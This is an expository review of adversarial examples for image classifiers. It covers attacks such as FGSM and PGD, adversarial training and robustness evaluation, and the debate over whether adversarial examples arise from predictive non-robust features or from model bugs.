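# Adversarial examples, learned features and robustness to distribution shift

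## What adversarial examples are and what generalisation means here

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, while the correct answer stays the same. The standard case is an image classifier, a neural network that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. For example, someone adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog, and the network returns "ostrich" although people still see the same dog. Even networks that label new, unaltered photographs very accurately have this weakness. It is therefore of interest well beyond computer security, because it raises doubts about what the networks learned from their training pictures.

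More formally, let x be a picture that a classifier f correctly labels y. An altered picture x′ is an adversarial example for f at x if f(x′) differs from y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein (2020) use this definition in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The formula omits an essential condition, that y is still the right label for x′. Researchers keep ε small so that this condition holds. If an attacker may change every pixel by more than half its range, they can turn any image uniformly grey, and y no longer applies. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this point about an earlier evaluation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

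The budget depends on how one measures distance. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single input value, and the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended models, sets the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the L-infinity budget is 4/255. The CIFAR-10 L-infinity budget lets an attacker shift every colour value by 8 of the 255 steps in which image files store brightness. The L2 budget allows only two or three steps per value if the attacker spreads it evenly over the picture,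 but an attacker who puts it all into one value can move that value by half its range. Both budgets are crude stand-ins for "looks the same to a person", and *RobustBench* describes robustness to such changes as necessary but not sufficient.

### Discovery and attack transfer

By 2004, spammers were already evading simple filters by adding innocent words to their messages. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a surprisingly small change to a picture could make a deep network misclassify it. They chose a picture and a wrong label, then used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method, to search for the smallest change, measured by L2 norm, that made the network output that label. They succeeded on every sample they tried.

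Random noise reduces accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

They also found attack transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one model also fools another. They split the MNIST training images into two halves with no image in common and trained networks on each. Adversarial examples made with minimum distortion for a network trained on the first half caused an error rate of only 5.9% on a network of the same design trained on the second half, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the changes a little, to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for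 noise. Overfitting to particular training images can't easily explain why networks trained on separate images shared much of the same weakness.

Szegedy and colleagues ended the paper by asking how a network that generalises well can misclassify inputs that look just like ordinary ones. They guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets, which are so improbable that a test set almost never includes an input from one, but so densely scattered that almost every picture is near one.

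### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the "pockets" explanation with a much simpler one, which a linear classifier illustrates. The classifier multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and decides by whether the total score is above or below zero. An attacker with an L-infinity budget, who can change each input value by at most ε, moves the score furthest by changing every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Each change then moves the score in the same direction, and the total movement is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

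Put in numbers the size of a CIFAR-10 picture. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the worst perturbation moves the score by

0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96.

Now let a coin flip decide the direction of each push, with the size unchanged. Most of the pushes cancel. The average movement is zero and the typical movement (one standard deviation) is

0.0314 × √3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.017.

The chosen pattern is about 55 times as effective as the random one, even though both change each pixel by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of input values, so it grows with the size of the image. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the worst case on the same weights is smaller, about 0.28.

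Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave almost linearly because engineers build them from nearly linear components, which are easy to train. If so, a single step along the gradient should be enough to fool one. The loss measures how badly the model does on the correct label, and its gradient measures how the loss responds to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, FGSM produced error rates of 99.9% for a linear softmax classifier and 89.4% for a deeper "maxout" network. This ε is far larger than 8/255, but MNIST digits are nearly black and white and stay legible.

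The linear view also offers an explanation for why adversarial examples transfer between models. The effect of a change to the input depends on its direction, not on the exact point it reaches. Models that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that causes errors in one tends to cause errors in another. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether models make the *same* errors. When a linear classifier and a maxout network both misclassified an example, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The figure was 54.3% for the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is much less linear. The researchers claimed only that linearity explains a significant part of transfer, which seems about right for this evidence.

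This arithmetic takes the weights as given. If the weight vector had the same L2 length but was concentrated on a single pixel, the worst-case change in the score would fall from 0.96 to 0.017. A change of 0.96 also flips the label only if the original score was within 0.96 of zero. High dimension and linearity make the attack possible, but how much damage it does depends on how the model spreads its reliance over the input. Explaining why training would lead a model to spread it so thinly requires looking at features, which are the functions of the input that a model can use to predict the label.

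### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

FGSM takes one big step and trusts the slope at the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones and looks at the slope again each time. Against an L-infinity budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from the original picture plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel at the current picture.
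3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, pull it back to the limit. This is the "projection". Then return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds the attacker keeps the result, and often repeats the procedure from other random starts. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several test pictures and found that the peaks were far apart but had very similar heights. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD.

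That licensed a defence. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attack on one picture, and the outer minimum is the training. The training program runs PGD on each batch of pictures against the current network, then updates the network on the attacked pictures with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a version that needs less computation, with half the loss on clean pictures and half on FGSM ones. It cut their maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more. But Mądry and colleagues found that at larger perturbation budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples can overfit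 to the narrow set that FGSM produces and have no resistance to PGD.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained against seven-step PGD at ε = 8/255. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered test images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. PGD examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the network were a milder test, and accuracy on them was 64.2%. The same wide architecture reached 95.2% on unaltered images after ordinary training, so training against PGD lowered accuracy on those images by about eight points.

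### Why defences face a standard set of attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of useful size. When one attack fails on a picture, another might still succeed, so any measured figure is an upper bound, and testing with a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is.

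This happened often. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference that year. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which new attack techniques could get around. Croce and Hein showed how easily even PGD can fail. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves its decisions unchanged but raises its stated confidence to nearly 100%. The gradient of the usual loss then rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. A badly chosen step size also weakens the attack.

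Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings for the evaluator to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten points for 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second. Adversarial training held up far better. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

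Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test, and it works poorly for some defences. RobustBench therefore excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an internal optimisation loop, and encourages attacks tailored to the defence where the automatic result looks doubtful. Within those limits, AutoAttack is still the accepted protocol. Bunzel (2026) examined 186 adversarially trained models from the leaderboard in *VanillaBench*, and reports 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255. Its robust accuracy is well above the earlier 44%, but its clean accuracy is still 5.9 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

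### Generalisation to new, attacked and shifted data

Szegedy and colleagues asked how a network that generalises well could be so easy to fool. Here "generalises" meant that the network does well on new data from the same source as its training data. Statisticians write this as a low expected loss over one distribution D, which is estimated by clean accuracy on held-out pictures. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) defines the generalisation gap as the difference between that expected loss and the average loss on the training set. This definition doesn't cover how the network behaves near a given picture, so a network can generalise well and still be easy to fool. Its average loss over D can be very low even if every picture is close to one that it misclassifies, as long as D almost never produces those misclassified pictures.

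Generalisation to attacked data concerns those neighbours. The test pictures still come from D, but an attacker can alter each one within the budget. Robust accuracy measures performance under this attack, and it can never exceed clean accuracy because the attacker can leave any picture unchanged.

Generalisation can also mean accuracy on data from a shifted source, such as photographs taken with another camera or in fog. No one has optimised these inputs against the model, and the usual measure is a plain average. RobustBench's leaderboard for common image corruptions, for example, averages accuracy over types and severities of corruption. Neither this average nor robust accuracy sets a bound on the other. Fog can change pixels by much more than 8/255, so a model that is always correct within that budget may still fail on foggy images. Good accuracy in fog is also possible for a model that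 has no defence against tiny changes chosen to fool it.

Any link between the two has to come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is what the model learned. Goodfellow and colleagues compared ordinary classifiers to a Potemkin village, convincing on natural data and hollow elsewhere. Pressed into an argument, the thought has three claims:

1. Adversarial examples exist because of the features that models learn.
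2. Those same features also cause failure under distribution shift.
3. Robust features, which still predict the label after the worst change within the budget, can be learned with enough data, a large enough model or suitable training.

If all three claims hold, security against attackers and reliability in unfamiliar conditions are one problem with one remedy. But any of the claims could be false on its own. Claim 1 would be false if adversarial examples came from faults in the particular trained model, regardless of the patterns in the data. Even if features are responsible, the cause might be that they are real but fragile patterns ("non-robust features"), or that the network stores more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions ("superposition"). Claim 2 needs more evidence than the same networks failing both tests, since they could fail them for unrelated reasons. Claim 3 has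 some early support from Mądry and colleagues. Under PGD training, their smallest networks gave every picture the same label, while larger ones reached a steadily lower worst-case loss. Their experiments could not establish how far that improvement can go or what would be lost in achieving it.

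## Predictive features that a small change can reverse

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) is the best-known defence of the claim that adversarial examples come from learned features. Training optimises a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier learns any pattern that helps predict the label, whether or not people can see it. Some of these patterns are so faint that a change within the perturbation budget reverses them. The model then gives the wrong label because it responds to the reversed pattern as it would on ordinary data, where that response is usually right.

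This would fill a gap in the linear explanation, which left the model's weights unexplained. On the new account, the model has those weights because faint patterns actually predict the label. Ilyas and colleagues also doubt that linearity alone is enough to explain adversarial examples, since some work where the model is not locally linear, and less linear classifiers have not been more robust.

### Useful and robustly useful features

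Take a problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number. Ilyas and colleagues rescale every feature so that its average over the data distribution D is zero and the average of its square is one, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as good. The usefulness of a feature is then its average agreement with the label:

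ρ(f) = E[ y · f(x) ].

Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every input:

γ(f) = E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ].

A feature is robust if γ(f) is above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has ρ(f) clearly above zero and γ(f) below zero, so on attacked inputs it points, on average, to the wrong class.

Ordinary training cannot tell the two kinds apart, and the algebra is short. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight w, adds a constant b and takes the sign of the total. In the simplest version of the theory, the training loss is minus the average of y times that total, which works out as

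loss = −( b · E[y] + Σ w · ρ(f) ).

This loss depends on each feature's ρ(f) but not on its γ(f). More realistic losses are more complicated, but they also depend only on unattacked inputs. Adversarial training instead averages the loss under the worst-case change to each input, so relying on a feature with negative γ(f) raises the loss.

### A worked example

Suppose an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Given the label y, x₁ is normal with mean y and standard deviation 1, and x₂ is normal with mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. For either number, the obvious rule is to guess the label from its sign.

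With x₁, the class mean lies one standard deviation from zero, so the rule is right 84.1% of the time. With x₂, the mean is ten times closer to zero but the noise is twenty times smaller, so the mean lies two standard deviations away and the rule is right 97.7% of the time. If an attacker shifts each number by up to 0.2 against its label, the mean of x₁ can drop from 1 to 0.8, which lowers accuracy only to 78.8%. The mean of x₂ can drop from 0.1 to −0.1, two standard deviations on the wrong side of zero, which lowers accuracy to 2.3%. After the rescaling, x₁ has a usefulness of 0.71 and a robust usefulness of 0.57, while x₂ has values of 0.89 and −0.89.

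The most accurate classifier on ordinary inputs uses both numbers, weighting each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives x₂ forty times the weight of x₁. It classifies 98.7% of ordinary inputs correctly, but only 7.6% of attacked ones. The linear classifier that does best against this attacker ignores x₂ and gets 84.1% of ordinary inputs and 78.8% of attacked ones right. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it favors the first classifier, which is 14.6 points more accurate on them.

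Whether x₂ counts as non-robust depends on the attacker's budget. If the attacker can shift x₂ by only 0.05, it still gives 84.1% accuracy and is a robust feature by the definition. People choose a budget small enough that the changed input looks the same to them, which is why Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. They point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern.

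### Training sets restricted to one model's features

The example proves only that such features are possible. A direct test of whether real image collections contain them would be to delete all the non-robust features from CIFAR-10 and retrain. Nobody has a list of the dataset's features, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as a substitute for one.

To build the robust set, the researchers started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. They treated the activations in its penultimate layer as its features, since the final layer only weights and adds them. For each training picture, they chose another at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same penultimate activations as the original. They added the result to the new training set with the original picture's label. The features that the robust network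 uses should therefore still predict the label. Everything else in the new picture comes from the randomly chosen one, which has no connection with the label. This assumes that the adjustment leaves unchanged any features that the robust network doesn't use, which the researchers could not check directly.

The non-robust set came from the same procedure with an ordinarily trained network in place of the robust one. Its pictures mostly resemble their random starting points, so to a person the labels look wrong. The researchers trained new networks on each set in the ordinary way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, with L2 budgets:

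| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, non-robust set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

So a network can become moderately robust without any attacks in its own training. The researchers got the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features, which is evidence against the idea that the images merely encode that network's weights. They attacked the network trained on the robust set with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and with a second loss function, and the result changed by at most two points. AutoAttack did not yet exist, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

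Training on the robust set gives much less robustness than adversarial training, particularly at the larger budget. Part of the difference is an ordinary generalisation gap. At ε = 0.25, the network had 77.3% robust accuracy on the altered pictures it trained on and 62.5% on unseen pictures altered in the same way. The further drop to about 48% on real test pictures comes from the difference between altered and real pictures.

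That difference may also explain why clean accuracy for the non-robust set fell from 87.7% to 45.6% when the researchers started the procedure from random noise instead of random pictures. Accuracy for the robust set was still 84.1%. The researchers suggest distribution shift as a possible reason for the drop.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a later reply to commentators, uses the robust set as a counterexample. Other researchers had attributed adversarial vulnerability to particular parts of the training setup, such as the optimiser or the network design. Networks trained on the robust set had all those parts and were still fairly robust, which rules out the broad claim that any one of them produces vulnerability on every dataset. However, the experiment still depended on adversarial training, which had produced the network that supplied the robust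 features.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

Two further training sets test whether non-robust features alone can support accurate classification. To build them, the researchers chose a target class for each training picture and used PGD to alter the picture until an ordinary network assigned it that class. They then labelled the altered picture with the target class. For example, a photograph of a dog with a faint pattern that makes the network output "cat" is labelled "cat" in the training set.

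The researchers chose a random target class for each picture in the *random-target set*. In the *fixed-target set*, they gave each class the label of the next class in the list, and the last class the label of the first. In CIFAR-10's usual order, every dog is therefore labeled "frog" and every frog "horse". The L2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet that the researchers sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects.

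New networks were trained in the ordinary way on these pictures, then tested on unmodified test pictures with their true labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, clean accuracy was 95.3% after training on the original set, 63.3% after the random-target set and 43.7% after the fixed-target set. On Restricted ImageNet, the three figures were 96.6%, 87.9% and 64.4%.

The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to interpret than the CIFAR-10 ones because the nine groups are very unequal in size. The dog group contains 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes used, so a classifier that always answered "dog" would score about 58% unless the researchers balanced the test set. Training on either relabelled set would not produce such a classifier, because "dog" is not the most common label in either.

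The fixed-target set gives stronger evidence than the random-target set, even though its accuracies are lower. With random targets, the attack can also shift robust features slightly, making them predictive of the new label. Suppose an attacker in the two-feature example shifts both numbers by 0.2 towards a random target t. The true class has no connection with t, so the average of x₁ among inputs labelled t is 0.2t. This correlation is weak but has the right sign, so a classifier that could use only x₁ would learn to give it a positive weight and would then get 84.1% on ordinary data. Good test accuracy could therefore come from the robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues accept this possibility, which is called robust feature leakage. Gabriel Goh, whom Ilyas and colleagues cite, measured it on the real random-target set and found that it could account for a small amount of test accuracy.

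Fixed targets rule out this route. With two classes, the target is always the opposite of the true class. The average of x₁ among inputs labelled t is now −t + 0.2t = −0.8t, so x₁ has a strong negative correlation with the assigned label. A classifier that relied on x₁ alone would learn a negative weight and get only 15.9% of ordinary inputs right. The average of x₂ is −0.1t + 0.2t = 0.1t, the same relation to the label as in ordinary data. The best classifier for this training set scores 93.1% on ordinary data, although every training label was false. Its accuracy comes from x₂ and is reduced by its use of x₁.

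On CIFAR-10, the researchers also scored networks against the shifted labels to check which of the two associations they had learned. The network trained on the fixed-target set gave the true class for 43.7% of test pictures and the shifted class for 16.2%. So it followed the invisible pattern much more often than the visible object, though both predicted the training labels.

They then rebuilt the fixed-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network, whose features a small change cannot easily push to the target. This time the new network gave the true class for only 5.8% of test pictures and the shifted class for 65.5%, labeling dogs as frogs, for example. I think this contrast is hard to explain unless the attack on the ordinary network had added something predictive to the pictures.

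The 43.7% figure shows that the target-class pattern is predictive enough to learn from, even when the visible object is evidence for a different class. It doesn't measure how much an ordinary network depends on non-robust features. PGD makes the pattern as strong as the budget allows, so the pattern may be stronger in these pictures than in natural pictures of the target class.

To avoid overstating accuracy, the researchers report it at the end of training rather than at its best point, because held-out pictures from a relabelled set can't be used to decide when to stop. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected later by other researchers, in case their own choices had been fitted to the usual test pictures. On CIFAR-10.1, accuracy was 44% for networks trained on the fixed-target set and 55% for those trained on the random-target set.

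### Why attacks transfer between models

If adversarial examples reverse predictive features, they should transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues found. Two networks trained on different samples from the same source tend to learn the same predictive features, including the fragile ones, so a change that reverses those features will fool both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five architectures (VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50) on the fixed-target set they had made by attacking a ResNet-50. An architecture that learns a lot from this set presumably tends to pick up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, so the ResNet-50's adversarial examples should more easily fool ordinarily trained networks of that architecture. Test accuracy after training on the fixed-target set was between 25% and 50%, attacks transferred between 60% and 100%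 of the time, and, as expected, the two tended to rise together. They also did so when an attack counted as successful only if the second network predicted the attacker's target class.

The sample is small, with five architectures and one source network. Similar architectures might also share faults unrelated to the data, and these too would help attacks transfer. But shared faults alone would not raise accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures, so they don't easily explain why the two measures rise together. The link also holds when attacks don't transfer. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples of this kind, and a new network trained on them did not learn the task.

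### A mismatch between two ways of measuring distance

Ilyas and colleagues also proved where the vulnerability comes from in a case with two classes, each a Gaussian distribution. The distributions are centred at μ and −μ and have the same covariance matrix Σ, which sets their shape. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, then assigns each new point to the class under which it is more probable.

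This learner in effect measures distance in standard deviations, which statisticians call the Mahalanobis distance. The attacker's limit is set in the L2 norm, which treats all directions alike. In the two-feature example, a shift of 0.2 has the same L2 length along either axis, but it is a fifth of a standard deviation along x₁ and four standard deviations along x₂. An attacker gets the most effect by moving points in directions where the data vary little.

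The theorem puts a number on this. Let vᵢ be the variance of the data in direction i, and let the attacker pay a price C for each unit of squared distance, with C high enough that C·vᵢ is above 1 in every direction. (The paper prints the theorem with plain distance, but the proof fits squared distance.) Up to a constant factor, the attack raises the learner's loss by

Σᵢ [ ( C·vᵢ / (C·vᵢ − 1) )² − 1 ].

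With C = 2 and two directions of variance 1, the extra loss is 3 + 3 = 6. With variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, the extra loss is about 1.4 + 35 = 36.4, nearly all of it from the narrow direction. For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when the cloud is equally wide in all directions, which is when the data's geometry matches the attacker's norm.

A second theorem describes the effect of adversarial training, at least for small budgets. The learned centres are still the true ones, but the learned cloud is rounder than the true one and gets rounder as the budget grows. In the two-feature example, setting the rounding term to 0.1 changes the learned variances from 1 and 0.0025 to about 1.19 and 0.12, and x₂ drops from forty times the weight of x₁ to about the same weight. Clean accuracy falls from 98.7% to about 86%, while accuracy under shifts of 0.2 rises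 from 7.6% to about 76%. Ilyas and colleagues describe adversarial training as imposing a prior, a built-in preference for features that fit the attacker's norm. The loss of clean accuracy is consistent with a trade-off that *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) had proved in a related setting.

The rounding also affects the classifier's gradients. Researchers had noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained image networks look more meaningful to people. In the Gaussian case, a third theorem compares the worst case for each classifier and shows that robust training aligns the gradient more closely with the line between the two class centres.

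The theorem about vulnerability only partly explains misclassification, though. Its formula measures how improbable an attacked point becomes under its own class, and it does not contain μ. A narrow direction therefore adds to the measured vulnerability even if both classes have the same average along it and it carries no information about the label. For the attack to flip labels, the narrow direction must also separate the classes, as x₂ does.

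Results on Gaussian data may also fail to carry over to real images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) describes a simple two-class Gaussian problem in which a classifier can reach perfect clean accuracy after an arbitrarily strong attacker has altered its training data, even if nearly all the labels are then wrong. This does not happen with CIFAR-10. The Gaussian learner also has no hidden layers. *Feature Purification* (2020) argues that earlier theory had not explained what adversarial training changes inside a network or why attacks transfer between independently trained networks, and offers a first mathematical answer for certain simple networks. The case for non-robust features in real images therefore rests much more on the relabelled training sets than on the theorems.

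### The scope of the claim

Engstrom and colleagues contrast two possible worlds. In World 1, attackers exploit features that a network has learned to use, perhaps through overfitting, even though they don't help it classify natural images. In World 2, attackers exploit features that do help. A network trained on adversarial examples from World 1 would learn to rely on useless features and would fail on ordinary test images. The networks trained on the relabelled sets did not fail, so World 1 cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

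Engstrom and colleagues accept proofs by others that overfitting and high dimension can also cause vulnerability, and they say they did not mean to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They argue that fixing such faults will not be enough while networks can still use fragile features. They also don't hold the dataset solely responsible, since it may contain a predictive non-robust feature that only certain architectures can learn.

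In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, Goh (2019) shows that the definitions also have a weakness. The sum of a robust, predictive feature and a fragile one that predicts nothing can correlate with the label on ordinary data and reverse under attack, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definitions allow this, but reply that the fixed-target experiment rules it out as an explanation of their results. An attack on such a sum would flip only the fragile part, and the predictive part would still indicate the original class. A network trained on those pictures would learn the wrong label for the predictive part and do badly on the test set.

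The remaining claim is that ordinary image collections contain features that predict the labels of new pictures from the same source but that a small change can reverse, and that ordinary networks use these features. "Predict" here refers to ρ(f), an average over one distribution D, so a feature can have a high ρ(f) on CIFAR-10 and a low or even negative one on pictures from another source.

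## Adversarial examples that carry no predictive feature

Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples labelled with the attacker's target class, and those networks classified ordinary pictures fairly well. To get from there to the claim that adversarial examples come from features, one needs three premises:

1. The perturbations carry information about the target class.
2. That information comes from patterns in the data and isn't a quirk of the attacked network.
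3. Ordinary networks rely on those patterns, which is why the attack works.

All three claims concern the perturbations that PGD finds. Even if the claims are true, other perturbations within the same budget might fool a network without containing any predictive feature. Researchers in this debate call such an adversarial example a "bug" because it exploits a fault in one trained network.

In 2019 the online journal *Distill* invited comments on the argument and published six of them with replies from the original authors. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Nakkiran, both initially sceptical, each reimplemented the relabelling experiment successfully. Nobody reported a failed replication, and the disagreement was about what the result means.

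### How much of the information is robust

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much of the random-target result could come from robust features that PGD had shifted slightly towards the target. He used linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values, because he could calculate their robustness exactly. If a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of the sum over the data, then against an L2 attacker

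robust usefulness = E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖ / σ.

The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the most an attacker can subtract from it. This formula comes from Goh's other comment, on examples of non-robust features.

Goh took ten linear features, one per class, from a robust linear classifier for CIFAR-10. He trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled set using only those ten features, and tested it on the ordinary test images. Accuracy was 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set, compared with 10% for guessing.

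Goh compares the 23.5% with a full network's accuracy of 88%. In the current version of the paper by Ilyas and colleagues, the figure is 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet and 63.3% for CIFAR-10. The right comparison is 63.3%, since Goh's features and test pictures come from CIFAR-10. After subtracting the 10% expected from guessing, the ten features recover 13.5 of 53.3 points, or about a quarter. That is a lower bound, because nonlinear robust features could recover more. Ilyas and colleagues also built a random-target set by attacking an adversarially trained network. Training on it gave 25.2% accuracy, some of which is presumably due to leakage too.

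The fixed-target result is below chance, as expected for a set whose robust features point to the wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the set to do this, and Goh agreed that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the set's 43.7% accuracy. So the perturbations carry non-robust information about the target.

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the random-target procedure to medical images. To a radiologist, the resulting images would look unchanged but mislabelled. The paper argues that any accuracy above chance must therefore come from non-robust features alone. Goh's 23.5% accuracy from leakage is a counterexample, so a result only slightly above chance would not be enough to show that non-robust features are predictive.

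Nakkiran pointed out that the fixed-target result implies a way to attack training data. Suppose an attacker perturbs every training picture towards the next class but keeps the correct label. This is the fixed-target set with every label moved back by one, so a network trained on it should predict the class before the correct one. It would call cats birds and dogs deer, and based on the original result, it would make such errors 43.7% of the time. A person checking the training set would find nothing wrong with it.

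### An attack that fools only one network

In his main experiment, Nakkiran searched for perturbations that carry no predictive feature. He worried that PGD follows any gradient that leads to the target class. If aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, PGD may turn a dog into an "aeroplane" partly by making the picture slightly bluer, and blueness is a real cue for that class.

To avoid such cues, he trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights. His attack changes the picture x to minimise

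L(f, x, target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class),

where f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the ten others. The first term is what ordinary targeted PGD minimises. The second increases when the other networks stop recognising the dog, so the attack avoids changes that would also fool them. Otherwise the attack runs like PGD, stepping against the sum of the two gradients.

Nakkiran tested transfer on a newly trained network outside the ensemble and counted a success only if that network predicted the attacker's target class. He also used each attack to make a fixed-target training set and trained a new network on it. The perturbation limits were 8/255 for L-infinity and 2.5 for L2. The L2 limit was five times the one Ilyas and colleagues had used.

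| Attack | Success on attacked network | Transfer to a new network | Accuracy after training, true labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attack fools the network it was built against about as often as projected gradient descent (PGD) does, but its adversarial examples almost never fool other networks. A network trained on these examples learns the shifted labels, as one would expect if the perturbations contained no features that predict the target class.

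The second term might strengthen the evidence for the true class, and in a fixed-target set this would by itself push a new network towards the shifted labels. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) largely addressed this concern in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* by using random targets, so the true class had little or no connection with the label. Ordinary PGD gave 62.0% test accuracy, close to the original 63.3%, while Nakkiran's attack gave 11.3%. With fixed targets, the figures were 33.4% and 7.8%.

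Engstrom and colleagues accepted the result, which doesn't contradict their limited claim. They added that Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit the relationship between transfer and learning that the team had found across architectures.

Another part of their reply is weaker. They argued that if PGD leaked only a little non-robust information, a network trained on the fixed-target set would rely mostly on the visible object, but their network predicted the true class more often than the shifted one. Nakkiran's L2 run matched this result, but in his L-infinity run the network predicted the shifted class 40.4% of the time and the true class 23.7%. That 23.7% is still far above the 2.5% from his own attack, so the non-robust information is clearly present. How strongly a network relies on it seems to depend on the attack and the training details.

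### Learning from another network's mistakes

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the information comes from the data at all. A trained network had produced the perturbations, so a new network might be copying the old one through them. This is called distillation, which means training one model to imitate another by using the other model's outputs as labels.

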